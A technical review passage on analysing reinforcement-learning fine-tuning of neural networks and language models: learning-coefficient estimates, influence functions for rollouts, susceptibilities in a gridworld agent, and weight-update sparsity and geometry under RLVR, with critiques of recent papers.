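In pretraining, the usual defence of estimating the LLC before a model reaches a minimum comes from *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025). Chen and Murfet break a text distribution into patterns of different strengths and prove, under certain assumptions, that the weakest patterns hardly affect LLC estimates. A model can then be close to a minimum for the patterns that do affect the estimate, even if it has not finished learning the rest. The sampling temperature determines how weak a pattern can be and still affect the estimate. The argument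 relies on the log-probability loss, and nobody has shown that it holds for regret. Ignoring weak patterns is also riskier for an agent, because a rare skill can decide whether a whole trajectory succeeds.

### What exists for language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an LLC estimate for a language-model policy during RLHF or RLVR. The closest work in the RLHF pipeline is *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which samples a posterior around a 9-billion-parameter reward model and uses the samples to calculate susceptibilities, which measure how the model would respond to reweighted training data. The reward model learns from fixed preference pairs with an ordinary log-likelihood, so the difficulties with self-generated data don't arise.

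The grid experiment's settings would require a very large amount of sampling on a language-model policy. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates with 1,000 responses each generates a million responses, and the LLC estimate for a single checkpoint would need 144 times as many. Using fewer responses makes the estimate noisier, because the estimator multiplies every error by nβ. If the success rate at w* is near one half and we measure it with 1,000 responses, its standard error of 1.6 percentage points becomes an error of 16 in the LLC.

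Model size also makes sampling difficult, even without reinforcement learning. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied a pretrained model with a billion parameters. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the pretrained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the prior.

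Ji and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so the checkpoint does not need to be a minimum of the loss. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and positive wherever the predictions change, so the checkpoint is always an exact minimum of the divergence. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, we could average the divergence over one fixed set of the checkpoint's rollouts, which would also let us reuse the same sample again.

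The resulting LLC would describe how tightly the weights constrain the policy's behaviour. In a quadratic approximation, it is half the number of directions whose Fisher eigenvalue is well above a cutoff set by the sampler, so it may add little to the Fisher information. Its definition also doesn't include reward, so a change that only rewords correct answers would count as much as an equally large change that makes them wrong.

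## Tracing behaviour back to data, starting states and rewards

The LLC can't show which training experience produced a particular behaviour. Influence functions address that question in supervised learning, and researchers have adapted them to reinforcement learning in two ways. One follows individual rollouts through the training run, and the other measures how policies near the current one would respond to a small change in the task.

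### What deleting a rollout means

The classical influence formula from the first section, −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ, assumes a fixed training set, a local minimum w* and an invertible Hessian H. Pretraining already strains the last two assumptions. In RL fine-tuning the training set isn't fixed either, which is a more serious problem because a rollout's influence then includes its effect on later data. Deleting one rollout from an early update slightly changes the next policy and therefore the rollouts it generates, and the difference carries through to the end of the run, whereas deleting one document from a pretraining set leaves the other documents unchanged.

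In the one-action example, suppose that deleting a rollout has shifted w slightly from its original path, and that the policy now answers A 80% of the time. The next update uses the advantage times log-probability surrogate with a baseline of 0.8 and a learning rate of 1. If we replay it on the original rollouts, the whole shift in w remains, because this surrogate is linear in w. If the shifted policy generates its own rollouts, only 90.4% of the shift remains on average, because a higher w produces fewer Bs, and Bs supply most of the upward push on w. The 9.6% reduction comes from the outer-product term in the Hessian of the expected return.

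The true effect of deleting a rollout is also hard to measure by retraining. Suppose the deletion changes the final success rate by 0.01 percentage points on average, while repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. We would need 20,000 runs with the rollout and 20,000 without it just to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect.

### Attribution within one update

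Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of PPO at a time, during which the rollouts are fixed. They score each record, a single action with its state, reward and advantage estimate. To compute the score, they take the dot product of the gradient of the record's training objective and the gradient of a target, then sum over the gradient steps that used the record. A positive score means that the record moved the weights in a direction that improves the target. This method, called TracIn, does not require computing a Hessian or training the model to a minimum.

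One target is the log-probability of a chosen action. The other is the average of advantage times log-probability over rollouts from the policy at the start of the round. As the second section showed, this average has the same gradient as the expected return at that policy, although its value means little.

In the one-action example, the target's gradient is 0.16. A record of answer B with the correct advantage of −0.8 pushes w up by 0.64 and scores about +0.10. If the value network wrongly gives B an advantage of +0.1, the record pushes w down by 0.08 and scores −0.013. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in FrozenLake, a small navigation task, where many of the most harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign, judging by averages over extra rollouts from the same state and action.

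They then filtered out some of the records with negative scores before each update. Across several games and control tasks, this cut the number of rounds needed to match standard PPO by 20–67%. Discarding records at random did worse than standard training. They also trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the data, and training needed less than half as many rounds, so running time fell to about a quarter.

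These gains show that the scores can improve training, but they do not test whether the scores predict what would happen without a given record. Hu and colleagues say that their method has no clear counterfactual interpretation. In the control tasks, the target uses the same rollouts as the update, so at the start of a round each score is the product of a record's gradient and the batch's average gradient. A record's gradient can oppose the average because its advantage is wrong, or because its advantage is correct for a rare situation.

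### Responses that share a baseline

GRPO creates another difficulty, because deleting one response changes the advantages of the others in its group. The earlier group had one right response and three wrong ones, and we will assume the wrong ones are identical. Deleting the right response leaves all the rewards equal, so the update disappears. Deleting a wrong response instead lowers the right one's advantage from 1.73 to 1.41, but the update still grows by 9% because it is averaged over three responses instead of four. If we scored that wrong response with fixed advantages, we would count it as helpful, since lowering its probability raises the probability of the right answer.

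Deletion effects therefore do not add up to the total update. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) instead defines influence so that the values for all data points sum to the change in the objective over training. Both definitions are reasonable, but they can rank the same responses differently.

Treating the whole group for one prompt as the unit is simpler. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) measures how a small policy-gradient step on one problem changes the log-probability of a solution to another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks this one-step influence into three factors: how similarly the network treats the two examples, a normalization term, and the gap between the current prediction and its target. The thesis applies the method to supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. One-step measures can show that learning one problem interferes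 with another, but not what happens after the step.

### Following a rollout through later updates

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define influence as the change in the final policy after deleting one use of a record and continuing training with new rollouts. They estimate it by following a small shift in the weights through each later update:

new shift = (I − ηH) × old shift + S × shift at the start of the round.

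Here η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the training loss on that step's data. The first term keeps the later rollouts fixed, and S estimates the effect of generating different ones. A single backward pass through the saved training run scores all the records.

A training record's score can reverse when its effect is measured over several rounds of training instead of one update. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some records of actions that steadied the lander looked harmful at first but improved the policy several rounds later. One-update scores also tended to be too high for actions late in an episode.

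Liu and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining over two rounds. For two simulated robots, they removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records and averaged 32 retraining runs for each. For FrozenLake, they estimated the effects of deleting single records from 256 retraining runs. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured effects:

| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
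|---|---|---|---|
| One-update score | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| Later updates, original rollouts | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 ± 0.16 |
| Later updates, with sampling term | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |

Tracking later updates helped on both robots, although the correlations are still low. The sampling term made no difference on either robot. It may have helped in FrozenLake, but the standard errors are too large to be sure.

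The tie on the robots is weak evidence that changes in later rollouts hardly matter. PPO's loss uses probability ratios, and in the one-action example its curvature on fixed rollouts is already −0.096, the correct total. The sampling term would add another −0.096 because its formula treats the ratio's denominator as a constant, although the denominator changes with the policy that generates the rollouts. The term also uses only action probabilities, so the calculation doesn't account for later policies reaching different states, with or without the term. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect is limited under certain conditions, including a learning rate that falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the deletion, but they say it need not be small in general.

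They used the version without the sampling term to filter data. The algorithm trains for a window of up to five rounds, scores the records, returns to the starting weights, and retrains on the same rollouts without the most harmful ones. On six tasks, it needed 45–75% as many rollouts as standard PPO to reach the same performance, but it took longer overall on two of them. On the same toxicity task that Hu and colleagues used, with a window of two rounds, training was more than three times as fast as the standard method and more than twice as fast as one-update filtering. In a test on the two robots, windows longer than about five rounds did not help further. No one has measured how much an early rollout influences the final policy in a run with hundreds of updates.

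### Changing the task instead of the rollouts

Developers choose prompts, starting states, reward functions and environments, but not individual rollouts. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) study how the Gibbs posterior from the previous section responds to a small change in one of these choices.

Suppose that a change of size h turns the regret G(w) into G(w) + hD(w). Differentiating the posterior average of any behaviour φ then gives

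d/dh E[φ] = −nβ Cov(φ, D), at h = 0.

The covariance is over weights sampled from the original posterior, so one set of samples can predict the response to many changes. The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues use the same identity, with the loss on one training example in place of D.

If the regret is quadratic near w*, the sampled weights have covariance H⁻¹/(nβ). If φ and D are also nearly linear over the sampled region, the right side becomes the classical formula, −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇D. The sampler's pull towards w* is equivalent to adding a multiple of the identity to H. With the settings in the previous section, that multiple is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

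This approach avoids the problem of deleted rollouts because it evaluates every sampled policy on trajectories that the policy produces. It compares two versions of a task instead of two histories of a training run. However, it predicts how the posterior would move, and gradient training may respond differently.

Elliott and colleagues define changes to the starting states, rewards and transitions (what happens after each action), but they test only starting states. If G_s is the expected regret from starting state s, making that state slightly more common adds h(G_s − G) to the regret. For φ, they use the rise in regret when only one part of the network varies and the other weights stay fixed. The susceptibility of that part to state s is

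χ = Cov(φ, G − G_s).

The network from the cheese grid is divided into six parts: three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and the output layer. Each of the 14,520 starting states therefore has six susceptibilities, one for each part.

### What a susceptibility measures

Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive susceptibility as a sign that more episodes from s would make that part of the network more complex, and a negative one as a sign that they would make it simpler. It is safer to read a susceptibility as the response of the average regret on the original task, because its sign can be misleading about complexity. For example, if the regret is ½kw², the LLC is ½ for any positive k. Suppose the regret from one starting state is always twice the average. Making that state more common increases k but leaves the LLC at ½. The susceptibility is nevertheless −1/(2(nβ)²), because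 the larger k keeps the sampled weights closer to the minimum.

For one part of the network, the estimator also combines two sets of samples, one in which only that part varies and one in which the whole network does. The result is the covariance within the first set plus a second term, the part's average rise in regret multiplied by a difference between the two sets. That difference is larger for starting states that have high regret when the whole network varies. If disturbing the part barely raises the regret, the covariance is usually much smaller than the second term. A low susceptibility in a late layer may therefore mainly identify starting states from which the policy still does well when we disturb all its weights.

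The data fit this reading. Early in the optimal stage, a direction's susceptibility correlated with its average regret under whole-network sampling, with coefficients of 0.77 to 0.87. Elliott and colleagues take this as further evidence that the susceptibilities reflect real asymmetries in the model. But the susceptibility estimator includes the same average regret, so some correlation is expected.

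### Removing the streak states

During the up-or-left stage, most starting states from which the policy can't reach the cheese have susceptibilities near zero, but a few form "streaks" in the plots. In these states, the cheese is next to the top-left corner along one wall, and the mouse starts along the other wall that meets at that corner. These states number about 20 and account for less than 0.1% of training episodes.

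Elliott and colleagues guessed that the streak states help the agent move from the corner policy to the optimal one. They trained new agents without them. As a control, they trained others without the mirror-image states near the bottom-right corner:

| Starting states removed | Runs | Reached optimal stage by update 5,000 | Reached it by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
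| Streak states | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Mirror-image states | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |

This is the strongest result in the paper because it tests a prediction by changing the training distribution. However, the susceptibilities may not have been needed to find these states. A policy that heads for the corner from a streak state ends up one cell from the cheese, so a little exploration will often find it. The same policy leads away from the cheese when it starts from the mirror-image states. A control that removed other states near the top-left corner would help to separate the two explanations.

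### Steering the network's activations

Early in the optimal stage, the susceptibilities often cluster by the mouse's position relative to the cheese. When the cheese was equally likely to be in any cell, about 79% of 101 runs had one or two directions with unusually low susceptibilities in the second fully connected layer. To test whether the network processes these low-susceptibility directions differently, Elliott and colleagues recorded a layer's activations, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded them again. They then added increasing multiples of the difference to the original activations until the network no longer favoured moving towards the cheese.

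In the second fully connected layer, flagged directions needed a multiple 0.076 larger on average (79 runs, t = 6.67). The third convolutional block and the first fully connected layer gave similar results. The second convolutional block showed no clear difference, and the first showed a small one in the opposite direction.

The steering test does not use the posterior samples, so it is much better independent evidence than the correlation with regret. It supports the claim that flagged directions are more robust. It is less certain that the network uses a separate algorithm for them, since a single algorithm can be more robust for some inputs than for others.

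The training distribution can influence which direction stands out. When 30% of episodes started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese and the rest came from the uniform distribution, that direction was the only one flagged in 77 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% under uniform training. Uniform training favours no direction, so the asymmetry there must have another source. In tests with two sets of initial weights, runs that shared initial weights flagged the same direction even when their rollouts differed, so data attribution would not explain which direction was flagged.

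In some settings, a simpler rule based on the mouse's position relative to the cheese predicts which states resist steering nearly as well as the susceptibilities do. When half the episodes had the cheese in the corner, states with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese or directly below it resisted steering more than those with the mouse to the left or above. The difference was 0.25 in the 41 runs whose susceptibilities flagged right and down, and 0.17 in the 63 runs whose susceptibilities did not.

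### The LLC and the Hessian trace

As the LLC estimate falls during the optimal stage, the clusters of susceptibilities move closer together. Elliott and colleagues compared these changes with the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). Averaged over ten runs, the LLC had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the distance between clusters and 0.49 with the Hessian trace.

The first correlation, between the LLC and the cluster distance, is weaker evidence than it looks, because both fell steadily during training, with correlations with training time of −0.99 and −0.96. Any two quantities that fall throughout a run will be highly correlated within it. Comparing runs is more informative. Across runs, the size of the fall in the LLC was not significantly correlated with the size of the fall in the trace. When half the episodes had the cheese in the corner, the LLC fell in all 30 runs but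 the trace fell in only 16.

The weak link with the trace may partly reflect how they computed it. They multiplied the Hessian by 1,000 random vectors using double backpropagation through the REINFORCE gradient. If the code differentiates the usual log-probability surrogate a second time, it omits the outer products described in the second section. The estimated curvature would then be nonzero even where two moves are equally good and the true regret is flat. Most states in the grid have two equally good first moves, so the error could be large. An estimator such as DiCE would avoid this error.

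### Where the susceptibilities failed

By the end of uniform training, the criterion flagged directions in only 2 of 97 runs, compared with 80 of 101 earlier. But the directions flagged early in the optimal stage were still more resistant to steering than the others, by 0.127 at the end of training compared with 0.076 earlier. If we had looked only at the final susceptibilities, we would have concluded that the asymmetry was gone.

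One result also counts against the proposed explanation for the clusters. Elliott and colleagues suggested that agents keep a simpler routine from the corner stage for states that the corner policy already handles well. If so, runs that skipped the corner stage should show less asymmetry between two of the directions (right and down) and the other two. They showed more, with a difference of 0.193 at the start of the optimal stage, compared with 0.111 in runs that went through the corner stage.

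*Patterning* uses susceptibilities in reverse to choose training data that will produce a desired change in the network. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data produces a response dμ = χ dh, ignoring a constant factor. Of the data changes that come closest to producing a target response dμ, the smallest is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. In a supervised language model with 3 million parameters, reweighting tokens this way sped up or delayed the development of a circuit that continues repeated sequences. In a bracket-matching task, it changed how often models learned each of two algorithms.

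Elliott and colleagues informally tried the same method in the cheese grid to change the separation between clusters, but got no clear result. One possible reason is that the susceptibilities vary mostly along a single direction. If that direction accounts for 95% of the variance, the singular values for the others are at most 23% as large. Producing a response of the same size along any of those other directions would need a change in the starting states at least 4.4 times as large, and errors in the estimate would grow by the same factor.

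### Prompts and rewards in RLHF

For RLHF, Elliott and colleagues propose treating each prompt as a starting state and measuring how the policy would respond to changes in the prompt distribution or in the rewards. They also suggest applying susceptibilities and patterning to the reward model to find out which features of the preference data the model treats alike. This second proposal is closer to existing work on supervised learning because the preference data are fixed.

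Predicting the effects of reward changes could be especially useful. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small bonus for using bulleted lists would make answers less accurate. The bonus lowers the regret in proportion to how often the policy uses lists, so the predicted change in the error rate is the bonus times nβ times the covariance between list use and error rate across the sampled policies. If list use has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across these policies, the error rate has a standard deviation of 1 point, and their correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.0001. With nβ = 1,000, a bonus of 0.1 would raise the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

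Rollout noise could easily hide this effect. Suppose we measure both rates on the same 100 responses from each sampled policy, and that responses with lists are more often wrong, with a covariance of 0.05 between having a list and being wrong. Sampling noise would then add 0.05/100 = 0.0005 to the estimate, five times the real effect. Measuring the two rates on separate responses removes this bias but leaves the random error.

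In the grid, an optimal policy is optimal from every starting state, so reweighting those states does not move the optimum. Changing the rewards usually moves it, and changing the prompts can too if the model can't do equally well on all of them. When the optimum moves, the covariance still predicts how the posterior average responds, but Elliott and colleagues note that the link to the LLC needs more care.

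The main practical obstacle is compute. In supervised language modelling, one forward pass through a text gives the loss on every token, so scoring each set of sampled weights takes little compute. In reinforcement learning, we have to estimate the regret of each sampled policy from new rollouts. Even in the cheese grid, where the regret of each sample is exact, a checkpoint takes 35 sampling chains, five for each of the six parts and five for the whole network. These chains take half a GPU hour each on average, or about 17.5 GPU hours in total, which is more than four times the compute used to train the agent.

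For a language model, five chains with 1,000 usable samples each would give 5,000 policies to score. Scoring them on 1,000 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt, would take 80 million responses, in addition to the rollouts for the sampler's gradient steps. Elliott and colleagues therefore expect that RLHF will need a substitute for regret that takes less compute.

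## What can be read from the weights alone

Some diagnostics need only the weights from before and after training. They use no data, loss or rollouts, so we can always compute them after reinforcement learning. But their values depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and the number format of the stored weights. Researchers have sometimes treated them as evidence about curvature without measuring it.

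Several of these diagnostics use singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms. Each term picks out one direction in the input, multiplies it by a singular value and sends it to one direction in the output. The directions with the largest singular values are the matrix's principal directions. Spectral drift measures how much training changes the singular values, and subspace rotation measures how far it turns the principal directions. Update sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged.

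### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small part of the network, and estimated that about 70% of the weights were never updated during one of the training runs.

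Earlier work counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after fine-tuning differed by at most 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that this rule fails for small weights, because a change from 0.000001 to 0.000002 doubles the weight but counts as no change. They instead check whether the stored value changed at all, and find that 36–92% of weights stay the same after RLVR, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

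The share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the choice of rule. Using the fixed tolerance, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77% and 70% of weights unchanged in two models for which Zhu and colleagues report 54% and 46%.

### How rounding hides small updates

Most published models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. In general, the threshold is 0.2–0.4% of the weight's size.

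Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 needs at least 20 steps in the same direction to cross the threshold at which its bfloat16 value changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with GRPO at this learning rate. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

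Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps accumulate until they change the 16-bit value. If the code updates bfloat16 weights directly, steps too small to change a weight are lost, so rounding affects the training as well as the measurement. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that direct updates need a higher learning rate to compensate.

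Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares number formats in a 30-billion-parameter model and finds that sparsity is weak at 32 bits and strongest at 8 bits. Most of the weights outside Mukherjee and colleagues' small subnetwork therefore probably moved, but too little to change their stored values.

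Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small steps would add up in the 32-bit copy unless training consistently favoured some weights over others. But steps in random directions mostly cancel. One of their training set-ups makes 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. If a weight's updates have random signs, the weight typically ends up 0.000036 from where it started, which is enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.005 but not one of 0.02.

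### Learning rate, optimizer and training data

Miahi and Belilovsky call the learning rate the main factor controlling sparsity. Reinforcement learning typically uses a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning because large policy updates make training unstable. In their GRPO runs, training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. Comparisons between the two kinds of training therefore often involve different learning rates too.

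Longer training also changes more weights. Zhu and colleagues compare several models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point. In three of them, 46–54% of the weights are unchanged, compared with 38% in one trained for more than 3,000 steps.

The source of the training data may also affect how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, left 81% unchanged when the model had already trained on similar data, and about 7% when it had not. Some of these are public models whose full settings are unknown, so differences in learning rate could explain part of the gap. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports sparse updates in robot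 models after supervised training that limits large changes, so sparsity is not unique to reinforcement learning.

Sparse updates do not seem to require Adam either. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports them with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compare three training methods on mathematics with 8-billion-parameter models. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own responses and a stronger model guides it at every token. The last two columns follow from the paper's data on where visible changes occur:

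| Training | Weights unchanged | Smallest 30% of weights: share changed | Other weights: share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.1% | 99% | 90% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | 83% | 31% |
| RLVR | 77.2% | 68% | 11% |

Distillation and RLVR both started from the supervised model, which makes them easier to compare with each other than with supervised training. In both, small weights were much more likely to change visibly, as expected from rounding.

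### Do different runs change the same weights?

Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one middle block, an average of about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along rows or columns. The researchers interpret this as a bias set by the pretrained model.

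However, the chance figure assumes that all the weights in a matrix are equally likely to change. In all five runs, the same weights start out small, and small weights are the easiest to change visibly. With the RLVR rates in the table above, two otherwise unrelated runs would have an overlap of 0.36, while the equal-chance formula would predict 0.16. Weight size could therefore explain some or all of the excess overlap. A baseline that matches weights by size would help settle this.

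Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model before training it with RLVR. In both layers, they rotated two attention matrices so that the rotations cancelled out, and in one they also shuffled the attention heads. These changes altered individual weights but not the model's outputs. After training, the overlap between the model's weight updates and those from an ordinary run fell to chance level in the two altered layers and remained high elsewhere.

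The paper calls this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry produces the bias. But rotation also moves the small weights, and shuffling moves the heads, so a pattern caused only by weight size would disappear too. A better test would undo the rotation and shuffling in the 32-bit updates before comparing the runs.

### The three-part explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates":

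1. **KL anchor.** Each update changes the policy only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move.
2. **Model geometry.** The pretrained network steers the update away from principal directions and towards directions of low curvature.
3. **Precision.** Rounding hides the smallest changes.

The mathematics supports a limit on the size of an update more than a preferred direction for it. If one step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most K, and the smallest Fisher eigenvalue among the directions used is μ, the length of the update is at most about √(2K/μ). No singular value can change by more than this length, and if the singular values of the principal directions are well separated from the rest, those directions can turn only slightly. The same limits on singular values and principal directions would apply to a supervised update of the same length.

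Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the principal directions less than supervised training did. This held when they compared two 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores, one trained by each method. The singular values were also stable in models trained with preference data and in agents trained for web research and software engineering. In a representative layer, Shen and colleagues measured rotations of more than 10° after supervised training, about 1° after distillation and less than 0.5° after RLVR.

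However, a random update would also leave the spectrum nearly unchanged. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a small random update typically changes the largest singular value by about 1/4,096 of the update's length, while an update of the same length along the leading direction would change it by the full length. To show that reinforcement learning avoids principal directions, we would need to compare its updates with random ones of the same size.

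### Training only some of the weights

Experiments that restrict training to chosen weights avoid the rounding problem. Zhu and colleagues define principal weights as the largest entries in a version of the matrix rebuilt from only its principal directions. They trained different subsets of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, with these average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average score |
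|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 56.9 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 56.9 |

These results suggest that principal weights are less useful to train. But the two halves differ by only 1.5 points, and the paper does not report repeated runs.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, apply the idea to low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights frozen and train a product of two thin matrices added to them. The methods differ in how they initialize the adapter. Standard LoRA does not use the matrix's singular directions, PiSSA starts from the largest ones, and MiLoRA from the smallest. GeoRA starts from the main directions of a matrix that keeps only the small or non-principal weights. Averaging the paper's four mathematics benchmarks gives:

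| Method | Qwen 8B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 31.4 | 21.7 |
| PiSSA | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| MiLoRA | 31.9 | 22.4 |
| GeoRA | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| Training all weights | 33.8 | 24.4 |

GeoRA has the best average on both models, but PiSSA beats MiLoRA on both, so avoiding principal directions does not guarantee better results. However, PiSSA is less stable, and it collapsed at high learning rates in both papers.

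### Low curvature of which function?

The claim that RLVR moves in low-curvature directions could refer to the curvature of several functions. The theory in *The Path Not Taken* uses Fisher information, which is the curvature of the KL divergence between policies. Its experiments use principal weights instead, because an earlier study found that disturbing these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance and linked the drop to the curvature of the loss. The expected return is a third function, with its own Hessian.

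Zhu and colleagues say that measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning, so they infer it from the weight matrices. Shen and colleagues infer it the same way.

Large weights do not always have high curvature. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing the network's output. This reduces the loss's curvature with respect to the larger weights to one hundredth of its former value.

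There is also reason to expect the opposite of the claim. The earlier bound limits the expected return to a small slope in directions where Fisher information is low, so plain gradient steps should favour directions where it is higher. Gradients in the small control networks discussed earlier did favour high-curvature directions of the training loss. Adam could change this because it rescales each weight's step, so the question needs a direct measurement.

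Measuring Fisher information along the actual update would take much less compute than finding the Hessian's main directions. We could move the original model a small fraction of the way towards the trained one and measure the KL divergence on a fixed set of the original model's responses. Dividing this divergence by half the squared distance moved gives the curvature in that direction. We could then compare it with the curvature along a supervised update and a random one.

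### Rank and straight paths

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the matrices of weight changes had more than 99% of their maximum rank. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-1 approximation captures most of the improvement from training. These results are compatible because they describe different matrices. Wei and colleagues flatten each checkpoint's change into one row and stack the rows. If every weight moves at its own constant speed, the stacked matrix has rank 1, even if the change in the original weight matrix has full rank.

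Full rank can also be misleading, since rank counts tiny singular values the same as large ones. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.01 has rank 1,000, but nearly all of its squared length lies in one direction. Stable rank, which Shen and colleagues use, divides the squared length of the matrix by its largest squared singular value and gives about 1.001 for this matrix. Distillation and RLVR ended with similar stable ranks, although distillation moved the weights much further.

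*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* fits a straight line to each weight's value over training. The R² values cluster around 0.8 for RLVR and 0.4 for supervised training. A weight following a random walk without drift would have an average R² of about 0.44, so the RLVR paths are straighter than chance would explain. The RLVR paths stayed straight with SGD instead of Adam, and at a learning rate of 0.00001, which made training less stable.

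Wei and colleagues report an R² above 0.98 for movement along the leading direction in most weight matrices. This is weaker evidence, because a random walk in many dimensions would have an R² of about 0.96 by the same method. Their predictions are more convincing. For three models, they extended the line from the first 15–20% of training to the end:

| Model | Before training | Extrapolated | Fully trained |
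|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

This test again needs data, because the scores are accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Extending the line does not always improve accuracy. When *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* extrapolated the weights from the first 300 steps, accuracy on competition problems peaked at the weights predicted for about step 900 and then fell.

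### Choosing the score along a path

The best point on a path depends on how we score it. In the one-weight example from the first section, A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.1, people answer A 90% of the time, and the reference policy is at w = 0:

| Score | w = 0 | w = 2 | w = 4 | Best point on this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.886 | w = 4 |
| Loss on people's answers | 0.693 | 0.327 | 0.418 | w ≈ 2.2 |
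| KL from the reference policy | 0 | 0.328 | 0.603 | w = 0 |

We can compute the loss, but not the expected reward, on the same text at every point. We can also measure KL divergence on a fixed set of reference responses, but the usual KL penalty averages over the current policy's responses. KL measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved.

Two models are linearly mode-connected if the straight line between their weights has no significant loss barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that this commonly happens when models share an early part of training, or when researchers reorder the units of one model to match the other. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share much of their training, so a linear connection is plausible but not guaranteed.

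The size of a barrier also depends on how it is defined. The formula from *BUMP* in the first section assumes that the two ends of the path have similar losses, which isn't true of a path from a pretrained model to a trained one. If the error rate falls steadily from 50% to 10% along such a path, the formula gives a barrier of 20 points, because the starting model is 20 points above the average of the two ends. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) instead compares the highest loss on the path with the loss at the worse end, which gives a barrier of zero in this example.

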